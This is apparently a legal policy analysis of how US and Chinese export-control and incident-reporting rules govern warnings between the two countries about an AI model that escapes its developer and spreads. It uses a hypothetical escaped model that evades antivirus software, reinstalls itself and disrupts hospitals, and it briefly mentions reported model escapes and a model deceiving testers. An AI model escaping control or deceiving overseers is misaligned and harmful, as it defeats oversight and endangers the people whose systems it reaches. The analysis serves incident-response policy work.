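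The measures may not cover an escape that harms only foreigners. Suppose a Chinese model leaves its developer's computers without damaging them and then disrupts American hospitals. The developer could argue that it had no duty to report the incident within four hours because the incident did not harm the Chinese state, society or economy. Officials might disagree, since the escape could damage China's foreign relations, but the text does not settle the point. The Chinese government could therefore be slow to learn about the incident that the US government would most want it to report.

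The measures do not forbid a company from warning foreigners before or after it reports. They also do not require Chinese officials to pass a report on to another government. The reforms after SARS left a similar gap.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, increased the pressure to report properly by raising the maximum fine for the most serious failures to protect a network to 10 million yuan. They also added a general article on AI, which promises support for research and better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not require anyone to report AI incidents to the government or to warn other countries.

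Another amendment extends the law's sanctions from foreigners who attack China's critical infrastructure to foreign organisations and individuals whose activities endanger China's network security more generally. Chinese authorities can freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. Although the provision is probably meant for deliberate attackers, an American developer that tells Beijing its model has broken into Chinese computers is admitting facts that officials could use against it. The law does not guarantee leniency to a company that gives a warning.

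### Two systems for technology exports

China controls technology exports under two main systems. One is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, which covers military items, nuclear items, "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, other items that affect national security, and technical data related to any of these. The law applies when a controlled item leaves China and when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreigner. A Chinese engineer in Hangzhou could therefore make an export by explaining controlled technology to an American visitor in her office. The US deemed-export rule works in a similar way.

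China defined technical data broadly in a 2025 notice on rare-earth technology. The notice covered design drawings, process settings, computer programs and simulation data, and it applied to everyone in China and to Chinese citizens abroad. China suspended it for a year in November 2025 after trade talks with the United States. The notice's definitions applied only to rare earths, but a similar notice for AI would cover much of item F.

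No entry on China's dual-use list appears to cover general-purpose AI models. The Export Control Law can still require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or should know, that the item might endanger national security, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism. The commerce ministry has 45 working days to decide on a dual-use licence application.

The second system is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the commerce and science ministries maintain under the Foreign Trade Law. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. A July 2025 adjustment to the catalogue confirms that dual-use technologies fall under the export control system instead.

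Getting a licence for a restricted technology takes two steps. First, the ministries have 30 working days to review the proposed export, and the company may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party until they approve it. After the company signs a contract, the commerce ministry has another 15 working days to issue the licence. This process suits commercial sales, but a team sharing incident details with another government might have no contract to sign.

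A warning is arguably not a technology export at all. The State Council's regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free warning does not clearly fit any of these. But the regulations also mention technical services, and officials could describe weeks of joint investigation with American engineers as technical cooperation. The argument is therefore strongest for a single message sent on the first night of an incident.

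### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three of them concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final list by early December.

An annex sets the thresholds for models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article for a Chinese current affairs magazine, reports that the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions: it was trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or it ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The United States used the same computation threshold in its model weights entry, which it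 has since removed. The third condition is unusual because a model could drop out of the top ten without changing, if a competitor released a better one.

The draft also uses the Data Security Law's categories of "important" and "core" data. A model trained on important data and used to provide services would be restricted, and one trained on core data would be prohibited. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state media account, explains that this applies however small the model is. A small model trained on sensitive records from China's power grid could therefore face stricter controls than a much more capable one trained on public text.

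Agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can reach the restricted level if they break a task into at least 20 steps with specified accuracy, or if at least 60 of them work together effectively. A model that could spread through computers in several countries might well meet one of these conditions. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

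Two further entries in the draft could affect what China can share about an incident. Xinhua reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson said such technology could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it, and that China wanted to keep AI under human control. That is a good reason not to sell the technology freely. But an American team fighting a model that keeps rewriting its attack code would want to know how it does so, and the most useful explanation might fall under the prohibition, in which case no licence could authorise sharing it.

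The draft would not control technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. It would grant automatic licences for certain exports, including the open-source release of AI technology and joint research using foreign resources. A restricted technology would therefore still need an automatic licence before its first open-source release, though the spokesperson said such licences would be issued almost as soon as a company applied.

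Companies will not need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that installing such a model overseas would count as an export. The ministry explains that the difference depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. If it stays on the company's Chinese servers, a foreign user receives only answers.

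The spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries to prevent the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it. Under the draft, members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, would get extra help with exports for joint projects, but the United States does not appear to have joined. The draft provides automatic licences for restricted biomedical technologies in public health emergencies and humanitarian rescues, but Xinhua's report lists no equivalent for AI emergencies.

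### Registering an export before the list is final

The ministry's announcement also immediately required anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register the export on a ministry website first. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exports that had started but not finished by 16 October must be registered too. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination country, the technology, its intended use and its expected price.

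Registration is required in four situations:

- the company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- it allows someone abroad to use technology held in China, for example under a licence;
- the technology's owner, or whoever controls that owner, changes to a foreign party;
- the ministry tells the company to register for some other reason.

The last of these resembles an is-informed letter from BIS, since the ministry can use it to bring in a case that the other three do not cover. However, the announcement requires the company only to register, not to wait for permission. The ministry says in its published answers that the purposes are to learn about demand for such exports and guard against possible risks. Officials would at least hear about a planned transfer in time to object.

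The process seems quick for ordinary releases. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天, an account close to the government. The account was defending the policy, so it had a reason to choose successful examples. Both companies were also making planned commercial releases to the public, and a developer that wanted to send a failed model to the US government would probably get more questions.

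### Items B, D, F and G from a Chinese developer

The table shows what the Chinese developer must tell its own government and what it may tell the US government. It applies if nothing in the message is a state secret, the model is closed and meets the draft's thresholds, and the final list has not taken effect.

| Item | What the developer must tell Chinese authorities | What it may tell the US government directly |
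|---|---|---|
| B: addresses and file fingerprints | Include in an incident report, within four hours if the measures apply | Probably yes, but needs approval if a law enforcement body receives data stored in China |
| D: the unfixed flaw | Report within two days if it makes the flawed product | Probably not, though it may tell a foreign maker |
| F: training and the failed safeguard | Register first if the details amount to a listed export | The failure probably yes; detailed training methods only after any registration |
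| G: weights or access | Register before licensing the weights for use abroad | Weights after registration; remote access needs none |

Complying with the middle column does not permit the developer to do what is in the last column. The ban on telling other foreigners about item D still applies after the developer reports it to MIIT on time. The developer also still needs approval to send the same logs to the FBI, even if it promptly reports the incident to the internet regulator. It should therefore ask for that approval in the incident report, so that officials who read about the danger also see the request.

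For item B, the developer could begin with the addresses of infected machines in the United States. These addresses are unlikely to count as important data in China, and American defenders need them most. File fingerprints should also be easy to share. A full list of infected Chinese machines could wait for the government.

If the developer cannot share item D, it may still be able to tell the US government which product to disconnect. The vulnerability regulations do not define how much detail a warning can contain before it counts as "vulnerability information". A warning such as "Take this brand of router offline" reveals that a flaw exists without explaining it, and a skilled researcher might then find the flaw. A lawyer might approve such a warning if lives depended on it, but could not be sure that MIIT would agree.

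Item F is easier to divide into what can and can't be shared. The draft covers the core technology of advanced models, so a short account of how the safeguard failed probably falls outside it, unless the account reveals a restricted training method. To share more, the developer could register any export involved and then publish a technical paper. American engineers could then read the paper, but so could people who might use it to defeat similar safeguards.

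Once the final list takes effect, the developer would need a licence to send the weights in item G, and the normal procedure could take nine weeks. It would be much faster for American investigators to query the model remotely on a server in Hangzhou. The rules matter less if the developer has already released the weights openly. 荣 expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to face no real restriction, even though both models exceed 2 trillion parameters.

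A closed model that copied itself to the United States has left China without a licence, but the developer has probably not broken the registration rule. The first three situations all involve a transfer, a licence or a change of ownership, and an escape is none of these. If the developer then gave the Americans permission to run the copy they had found, that could count as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. It could avoid this by telling them how to recognise and delete the copy.

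## Exceptions already in force that could carry a warning

US rules already contain exceptions that give the American developer more lawful ways to warn Beijing. They cover published information, government business, cyberattacks, technical standards and nuclear accidents. No agency appears to have applied any of them to an AI incident, so this section again relies on inference. Items A and B and most of item C need no exception, because they are not technology. The exceptions matter for the details that Chinese responders would ask for next.

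### Publishing the warning

The developer can take any unclassified part of its warning outside the EAR by publishing it, which also removes the problem of listed recipients. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, it could post the information on an open website or hand it out at a conference open to anyone interested. It needs no permission and could do this in minutes.

This leads to an odd result for item E. If the escaped model wrote an unpublished method for making a controlled toxin, the developer would need a license to email the text in confidence to China's health ministry. But the EAR would not prohibit the developer from posting the same text on its website, where anyone could read it, including terrorists. Other laws might prohibit posting it.

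The exclusion for published information makes sense because a license requirement protects very little once anyone can read something, and scientists could hardly work if they needed approval for each paper. But the exclusion depends on whether the public has access, however dangerous the text is. BIS has made exceptions for two subjects, keeping some published encryption software under the EAR, along with files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. It could presumably add another for hazardous text written by AI models.

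The exclusion also covers unpublished manuscripts that the author sends to foreign co-authors, journal editors or reviewers, if the author intends the work to become public. It would therefore let a Chinese professor co-writing a paper on the escape read the draft before publication, but not a ministry official who only wanted the facts.

A separate exclusion for fundamental research covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted secrecy restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in its FAQs that general research on software flaws may qualify. If a university team in California found a copy of the model and studied it with colleagues in Beijing, they could probably discuss their findings freely before publishing them, unless the developer had given the Californians its logs in confidence.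 The developer's own investigation is unlikely to qualify, since the company will want to keep some results to itself.

American courts have considered whether the government may require a license to share source code. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a military technology. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption source code but not a disk containing the same code, and a federal judge rejected his challenge in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, holding that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment by restraining his speech before he could publish. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide again. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that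 the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the rules were lawful.

These cases would help a developer that wanted to publish item C or F against the government's wishes. They would help less with a private message to a foreign government, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish and teach. A court also might not treat model weights as speech, because the cases concerned code that programmers write and read, while weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

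Publication may be lawful but unsafe. Posting item D would tell attackers about the flaw before the software's maker could fix it. Posting item B would show criminals which machines are already open to intruders. If the escaped model can browse the web, it might also find the warning and alter its files so the fingerprints no longer match. The developer could usually publish a short version of item A but would want to share the rest privately.

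### Does the US government need a license to speak for itself?

US agencies can share controlled technology without applying for a license if an exception covers the export. They normally rely on a standing one, License Exception GOV. Under the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an agency may export items for its official use. It may also export them to carry out a programme with a foreign government, if the programme is authorised by law and the President controls it by other means.

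GOV does not exclude China. A note bars many exports to the military, police and intelligence services of a few countries, such as Iran, but China is not one of them. A warning over the incident channel is likely to be an official use, so an official who decided to explain the controlled parts of item C to a Chinese ministry could probably do so at once. But GOV does not override other laws, so the official would need separate authority to share anything classified, even in an emergency.

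The agency must also be acting for itself, because GOV is unavailable when an agency serves as a "transmittal agent" for a private party, whether for convenience or for security. A developer that asks the State Department to forward a technical file to Beijing may still need its own license, but officials can use GOV if they read the file, decide that a warning would serve American interests and choose what to send. Their role could be hard to prove if they copied most of the developer's text, so they would be wise to record their decision.

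The developer's engineers can use GOV too, if they are working with the government under one of the arrangements in the table.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer supports an agency as a contractor | A contract, and work in a government building or under a federal employee's direct supervision | Covers only her official duties |
| The developer transfers technology under a government contract | A contract that provides for the technology | Excludes technology for developing or producing certain military items |
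| The developer supports an arrangement with a foreign government | An arrangement already in operation, a contract and written authorisation from the agency's head | Excludes items controlled to prevent the spread of chemical or biological weapons |
| The Defense or Energy Department asks for the export | An official written request or directive | Other departments cannot use it |

An engineer could join a call with Chinese officials from a State Department office if her employer had a suitable contract. The developer would need to sign that contract before an incident, because the parties are unlikely to negotiate one overnight. A written request from the Energy Department might take only hours. On its face, the provision covering such requests requires no contract and does not limit the destination. But BIS may not have meant it to cover an AI company's message to Beijing, and a lawyer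 would want BIS to confirm that it does. GOV may also not cover a recipient on the Entity List, because listings like Huawei's allow no license exceptions.

Another part of GOV lets companies send many controlled items directly to the agencies of "cooperating governments", which include Britain, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan but not China. A developer could therefore send a British ministry some technology that only US officials could give to a Chinese ministry.

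GOV allows international teams that check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention to examine American equipment and discuss controlled technology related to the site, as long as confidential business information is protected. That permission depends on a treaty, and no treaty provides for the inspection of AI models.

Section 126.4 of the ITAR contains a comparable exemption for transfers by or for the US government, covering official use and certain assistance and cooperative programmes. Most ITAR exemptions do not apply to transfers to China, but part of this one does, so officials might be able to use it to warn Beijing about a military exploit that threatened both countries. A developer should not rely on it unless officials have directed the transfer and confirmed that the exemption applies.

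### The exclusion for cyber incidents

The exception best suited to an incident warning exists because security researchers objected to the first controls on hacking tools. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign software maker often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it. Under the controls the Wassenaar countries agreed to in 2013, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might have needed a license to help the maker fix the flaw. Incident teams with members in several countries would have faced the same problem whenever one colleague explained an attack to another.

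BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports that the agency received almost 300 comments on its 2015 proposal to adopt the controls, and that many commenters warned it could cripple legitimate research. The United States renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar countries, and in December 2017 they excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the control on developing intrusion software. BIS adopted the change in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022.

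The EAR define both terms by the recipient and the purpose:

- Vulnerability disclosure is the process of identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to those responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
- Cyber incident response is the process of exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with those responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation, in order to address the incident.

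Anyone can use the exclusion without applying to BIS or notifying it, although BIS may later ask for information to check that the exporter complied. BIS's FAQs give computer emergency teams, network administrators and software developers as examples of suitable recipients. CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency team, should therefore qualify, so the engineer can probably tell its staff how the escaped model got past their antivirus software. The rules on listed and military recipients still apply.

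Under the 2021 rule, the exclusion applies to every type of recipient, including governments. One of the FAQs seems to contradict this, because it requires a license for exports to government bodies in countries such as China even when they are responding to an incident. But that answer is about a license exception for hacking tools, and it doesn't cover technology that the exclusion has already removed from the control list.

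#### Hacking tools and License Exception ACE

The exclusion covers only technology. To send software that directs or delivers intrusion software, the developer would need a license or License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which BIS created in the same rule. In the sample incident, the developer might capture a program the escaped model used to control other machines, and Chinese responders might want to study it.

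The eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* allows exports of cybersecurity tools to most countries but limits who may receive them. Government bodies in China cannot receive these tools under ACE, even to deal with an incident. An exception covers the national response teams of Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, so Taiwan's team could receive a program that China's team, CNCERT/CC, could not.

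| Recipient in China | Can it receive the tool under ACE to respond to an incident? |
|---|---|
| A ministry, or CNCERT/CC if it acts for the government | No |
| A private cloud company | Yes |
| A telecoms company in which the state holds at least 25% of the votes | No |
| A public hospital or a state-owned bank | Yes |

In the last row, ACE gives favourable treatment to civil medical institutions, banks and insurers, and does not count them as government bodies even if the state owns them. A public hospital in Guangzhou could therefore receive the captured program, but it would probably want to pass it to the emergency team, which knows how to analyse it. If the developer knew that the hospital would pass the program on, the developer could not use ACE to get around the limit.

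ACE is more useful within the developer's own team. An engineer in San Francisco whose only citizenship is Chinese can receive the captured program under ACE, because the limit on private recipients in China does not apply to deemed exports. She could not receive it under ACE if she were acting for a government.

That last condition can interfere with a group call. In an example from BIS's FAQs, an American plans to train a corporate partner's incident responders in a country subject to the same restrictions as China. If a few government officials and their consultants will attend, he needs a license to share controlled items with them. Similarly, the developer could send the captured program to a private Chinese cloud company, but not during a video call that ministry staff had joined.

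A company complained that people would have to check researchers' government ties before talking to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the requirement in its 2022 final rule, because otherwise governments could obtain the tools through people working on their behalf. This is a real danger, but during an incident the best private experts are likely to be advising the government.

ACE also forbids an export if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission. The exclusion for technology has no identical clause, but it covers only sharing meant to fix a flaw or address an incident. A developer would have difficulty relying on the exclusion if it knew Chinese spies would use its explanation to attack others. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply if the developer had only a general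 suspicion that a Chinese agency might do so.

#### Does the exclusion cover AI incidents?

BIS wrote the exclusion with ordinary cyberattacks in mind, but the definitions do not limit who or what may cause an incident. The EAR do not appear to define "cybersecurity incident", but an AI model breaking into computers in several countries should qualify under any normal meaning of the term. Hackers stealing model weights should also qualify, at least for information about the break-in.

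Other AI incidents do not fit because they involve no failure of computer security. For example, a user might get instructions for a biological weapon from a model that is working normally on its developer's servers, or a model might deceive its testers but do nothing outside the test. The developer would need another legal basis for sharing any controlled technology in a warning about such an incident.

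Even for a genuine cyber incident, the exclusion applies only to technology related to hacking tools and intrusion software. The engineer could use it to explain how the model attacked a server in Guangzhou, but not to share the recipe behind item E or the design of the developer's AI computers. If BIS later added technology for advanced models to the control list, it would have to extend the exclusion to cover that technology.

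The information must also be "necessary". Commenters asked BIS to include information that was merely useful, or that could prevent future incidents. BIS declined in 2022, mainly because it thought most of the sharing they described was not controlled anyway. In its FAQs, BIS is somewhat more generous and accepts that the exclusion can cover some training intended to prevent incidents.

This could matter for a warning sent before there is any incident to respond to. Suppose the developer finds in a test that its model can escape, and wants to tell Chinese companies with similar models. If the model escaped through a flaw in common software, the developer could treat the warning as vulnerability disclosure. It might also argue that a weak safeguard is a vulnerability, because a model is a kind of software and its maker is responsible for fixing it. BIS has not said whether it agrees, but item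 F is normally EAR99, so the developer would seldom need this argument.

### Standards work and nuclear accidents

Since 2022, BIS has allowed people working on technical standards to share some technology with anyone on the Entity List, a permission it first gave for Huawei. The permission covers EAR99 technology and some lightly controlled technology, as long as the participants intend to publish the resulting standard.

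The developer could not use this permission to send a warning during an incident, because a warning is not a standard, but it could help with preparation. Engineers from American companies and from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, could agree on a common format for incident reports. Lawyers could then review each part of the format once, in advance, instead of reviewing every message from scratch during an emergency.

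The clearest emergency exception for technology concerns nuclear accidents. The Energy Department regulates American help for foreign civilian nuclear programmes under its Part 810 rules. The eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* allows people to help prevent or correct a current or imminent radiological emergency that seriously endangers people outside the site. The department must judge that nobody can deal with the emergency by other means. The helper must notify the department in writing and may proceed if the department does not object within 48 hours.

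The department's silence therefore counts as consent in this case, but the same rules require its written approval within 45 days for ordinary safety advice to a foreign reactor.

The emergency provision can apply in China, but only at a plant that is under safeguards or has a US licence. Safeguards are measures, such as inspections, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian plants to offer for safeguards, so many of its reactors may not qualify. The provision also excludes sensitive nuclear technology.

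If the escaped model disrupted a Chinese reactor that did qualify, an American reactor company could explain how to keep the reactor safe. The AI developer would not need authorization under Part 810 to tell the plant which of its computers were infected, because that information is not nuclear technology. The provision does not cover AI technology, and BIS has no equivalent provision that does. Forty-eight hours could also be too long to wait while a model was spreading, though the department could presumably reply sooner.

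### How long a license takes

If no exception applies, the developer has to ask BIS for a license. BIS's *Part 750* gives the agency nine days to begin processing an application and, if necessary, refer it to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the application goes to a series of committees and, in rare cases, to the President. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the count can pause while BIS asks the applicant for information, checks the recipient or seeks assurances from a foreign government. An application to send the full text behind item E to a Chinese ministry might well be paused for all three reasons.

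BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average processing time of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications BIS processed in calendar year 2025, up from 60 days in 2024. BIS notes that the 2025 average is well within the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. But the average was only 38 days in 2023, according to a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

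Some exporters wait much longer. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 56% of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for firms with China as a main market and 135 days for the others. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, and about two-thirds of them were in the semiconductor industry. Firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the survey could not separate applications for China from the rest.

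The official average leaves out applications that BIS has not finished processing. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) mentions applications that had been pending for one to two years. Several firms told CSIS that BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the last stage until its leaders gave policy guidance. They also complained of particularly long delays for deemed export licenses, which an incident team might need for its own foreign staff.

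A license for a listed laboratory would be even harder to get. BIS granted only 16 new licenses for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025. BIS says these were for unusual situations, such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries.

BIS can handle urgent applications faster. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allowed applicants to request emergency processing by telephone. BIS alone decided whether the circumstances justified speeding up its own review, and it could only try to hurry other departments. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog* explains that the end user had to provide a statement of urgency, and that an emergency license expired 30 days after the end of the month in which BIS approved it. If BIS still asks for such a statement, the developer might need to get one from the Chinese ministry before it could tell the ministry what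 was wrong.

During a government shutdown, BIS also gave priority to applications for exports urgently needed to protect national security and the safety of life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. It provided a special email address for requests. A warning about a model that was shutting down hospitals could meet that description, but BIS does not appear to have promised a decision within a set number of hours.

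Finding out whether a license is needed can also take weeks. BIS has 14 days to classify an item and 30 days to issue an advisory opinion. BIS's *Part 748* requires a written or electronic request for any formal answer. But BIS staff also answered about 35,500 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, so the developer's lawyer could probably get an informal answer during office hours.

### Routes for items A to G

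The table covers only export controls. It assumes that the recipient is an unlisted civilian ministry coordinating the Chinese response, and that nobody has reason to expect military intelligence to benefit.

| Item | Lawful route | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| A: the fact of the incident | None needed | Immediate |
| B: addresses and file fingerprints | None needed | Immediate |
| C: what the model did | None needed for a plain account; the incident response exclusion for details of how it attacked computers | Immediate |
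| D: the unfixed flaw | None needed for the flaw; the vulnerability disclosure exclusion for how to exploit it | Immediate |
| E: hazardous text | None needed for the type of text; GOV or a license for the controlled text itself | Immediate for the type; perhaps hours under GOV, or months for a license |
| F: training and the failed safeguard | Not normally needed | Immediate |
| G: weights or access | Probably none needed; a license or an amended letter if BIS has restricted the model | Immediate, or weeks if restricted |

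The developer should send these items in separate messages. If it puts the captured hacking program or the full text of item E in the same file as the list of infected machines, the whole file may have to wait for a license. It could send the list immediately and give the rest to US officials, who can decide whether to pass it on under GOV.

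## Whether emergencies need a new legal exception

The existing exceptions leave some gaps. Without a license, the developer cannot send a Chinese ministry the hacking program it captured, or explain the model's compression method to a listed laboratory. The argument for a new exception that would cover emergencies rests on four premises:

1. Useful warnings contain details that the law restricts.
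2. The existing routes for sharing those details are too slow or too uncertain in an emergency.
3. Companies and officials would therefore hold the details back.
4. Regulators can draft an exception that does not give away dangerous knowledge.

No published source appears to make the whole argument about AI incidents, though several make parts of it about safety testing.

### Do useful warnings contain restricted details?

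The first premise is easy to overstate, because an early alert can help without any restricted details. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the think tank IAPS, would limit such a channel to factual, technical information and exclude intelligence and accusations. Such an alert would resemble items A and B and a plain account of item C. No US export rule appears to stop the developer from sending these to an unlisted civilian ministry.

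Restricted details matter more when the first countermeasures fail. Suppose Chinese responders delete the model from 200 servers, and a separate control program reinstalls it overnight. The responders would want to study that program, but License Exception ACE does not let the developer send it to a ministry. Doctors treating people poisoned by a chemical made from item E's recipe might want to know what by-products the method leaves, and a full answer could reveal part of the method.

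Current law therefore prevents governments from answering some follow-up questions, but not from sending most first alerts. An exception could be much narrower than "information about AI incidents" and still cover what responders can't get now.

### Can officials already permit enough?

Critics of a new exception could reply that officials already have the discretion they need. The President can direct the disclosure of classified information, officials can explain controlled technology under License Exception GOV, and BIS can amend its own letters. Commerce's June order to Anthropic also showed that it can forbid an export in an evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for that order plausible. Commerce can presumably permit an export just as quickly.

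A written exception might even make officials more cautious. Once a rule lists what a company can share in an emergency, officials may assume that everything else is prohibited.

However, discretion works better for messages that officials send themselves than for a developer's answers to technical questions. The developer has to find someone, possibly at night, who has the authority to approve the answer and is willing to do so. That person could be blamed if the information leaks, but probably not if a warning is never sent. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complains that Commerce published no criteria before it restricted Anthropic's models. Without criteria, a company also cannot predict when Commerce will grant permission.

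BIS's discretion also has legal limits. If BIS imposed a restriction by letter, it can loosen the restriction by amending the letter, as it did for Mythos 5. But the Entity List is part of the published regulations, so BIS would need to issue a license or change the rule before the developer could explain the compression method to Zhipu. Other departments normally review license applications.

The second premise is therefore much stronger for developers than for officials, but it does not prove that developers need an exception. BIS could instead promise to decide their license applications within two hours, which might work as well if it kept the promise.

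### Would companies and officials hold back?

There appears to be no public case of a company withholding an AI incident warning because of export or secrecy law. Companies have disclosed some embarrassing incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped, according to a news report reproduced in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The month before, it had disclosed that one of its models had entered an Australian government system.

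These cases do not test the premise very well, because a company can make a public statement without including controlled details. FIRST's suspension of Huawei is a better comparison, because FIRST excluded the company from exchanges about attacks when it was unsure what the law allowed. That case involved a listed company and malware samples, so it is close to the situation the developer would face with Zhipu.

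Supporters of a US bill on antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, make a similar argument about companies' silence. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says that when companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Even if he is right, a developer may still stay silent to protect its share price or avoid lawsuits, and a new export exception would not remove those reasons.

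Officials withhold information for different reasons. An intelligence officer with item H is protecting a source, so a legal exception would not make him willing to share it. The third premise is therefore most convincing for a developer that wants to help but has a cautious lawyer.

### Is political will the real obstacle?

The history of US-China hotlines suggests that law may matter less than politics, since an export exception would have made no difference in four crises when the hotlines failed. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a defence telephone link unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.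 That link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

At the Shenzhen summit in November, US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had just tightened its chip controls. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy to strengthen support for tighter controls, but not to end the safety dialogue. An official who asked for an exception that benefits Chinese responders would face a difficult political climate.

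This objection is a good reason not to expect much from a new exception, but a weaker reason not to create one. No American rule can help if Beijing refuses to talk. But even when both governments want to talk, a developer's lawyer still has to decide what an engineer may say, and goodwill between presidents does not protect the company from strict liability. Unwilling officials can also use the law as an excuse, as they did during the SARS outbreak. And because political will may not last, governments have a reason to change the rules while they have it.

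Karson and Koh think the channel is most likely to last if both sides believe they benefit from it. They would put civilian agencies in charge, since military contacts are more vulnerable to political disputes, and have staff use the channel regularly between emergencies. Regular use would also let lawyers find out before an incident which kinds of message cause legal problems.

### Can an exception keep dangerous knowledge back?

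An explanation of how the model avoids antivirus software could help China's emergency team find the model, but it could also help China's spies copy the technique. The developer cannot control who reads the explanation once it arrives. A government could also exaggerate or stage an incident to get an American company to explain its methods.

An exception could exclude the most dangerous content even in an emergency, such as the full recipe behind item E and the weights in item G. It should also leave in place the older rules on helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. CSET notes that the EAR have restricted exports of any American technology for such purposes for more than 30 years.

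Another test is how much the recipient would gain beyond what it already has. If Chinese responders hold a complete copy of the control program, an American explanation of one function may save them a day but teach them little they could not find out themselves. Just Security similarly suggests that before the government decides an American model's output threatens national security, it should consider whether foreign models can already produce the same information. The same question would be useful for a warning, but somebody would need to answer it within hours.

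However it is worded, an exception that covers flaws or evasion methods would carry some risk of misuse. The reason to accept that risk is that the incident is already causing harm. This is reasonable for a method the model is using on thousands of machines, since attackers can study it there anyway, but much less reasonable for one the developer has seen only in its own laboratory.

The four premises therefore support a narrow exception for follow-up details that excludes the most dangerous content, not a general right to share anything about an AI incident.

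### Proposals for safety testing and for the channel

No published proposal appears to include a legal exception for sharing details of an AI emergency with China. The closest legal proposals are about safety testing, and the proposals for a US-China channel are about who should talk to whom.

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to start with guidance that explains which kinds of license suit biological safety tests and sets guaranteed response times for urgent applications. They then propose a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a company can be sure it is acting legally. It would consist of a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR.

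The suggested conditions for the safe harbour include screening staff, keeping records for the government to inspect, and regular audits. Another suggestion is to limit it to people from "low-risk" countries, which would almost certainly exclude China. An emergency exception could use the same record-keeping and audits, but it would need another way to limit recipients, because the people most affected by an incident may live in the countries the US government trusts least.

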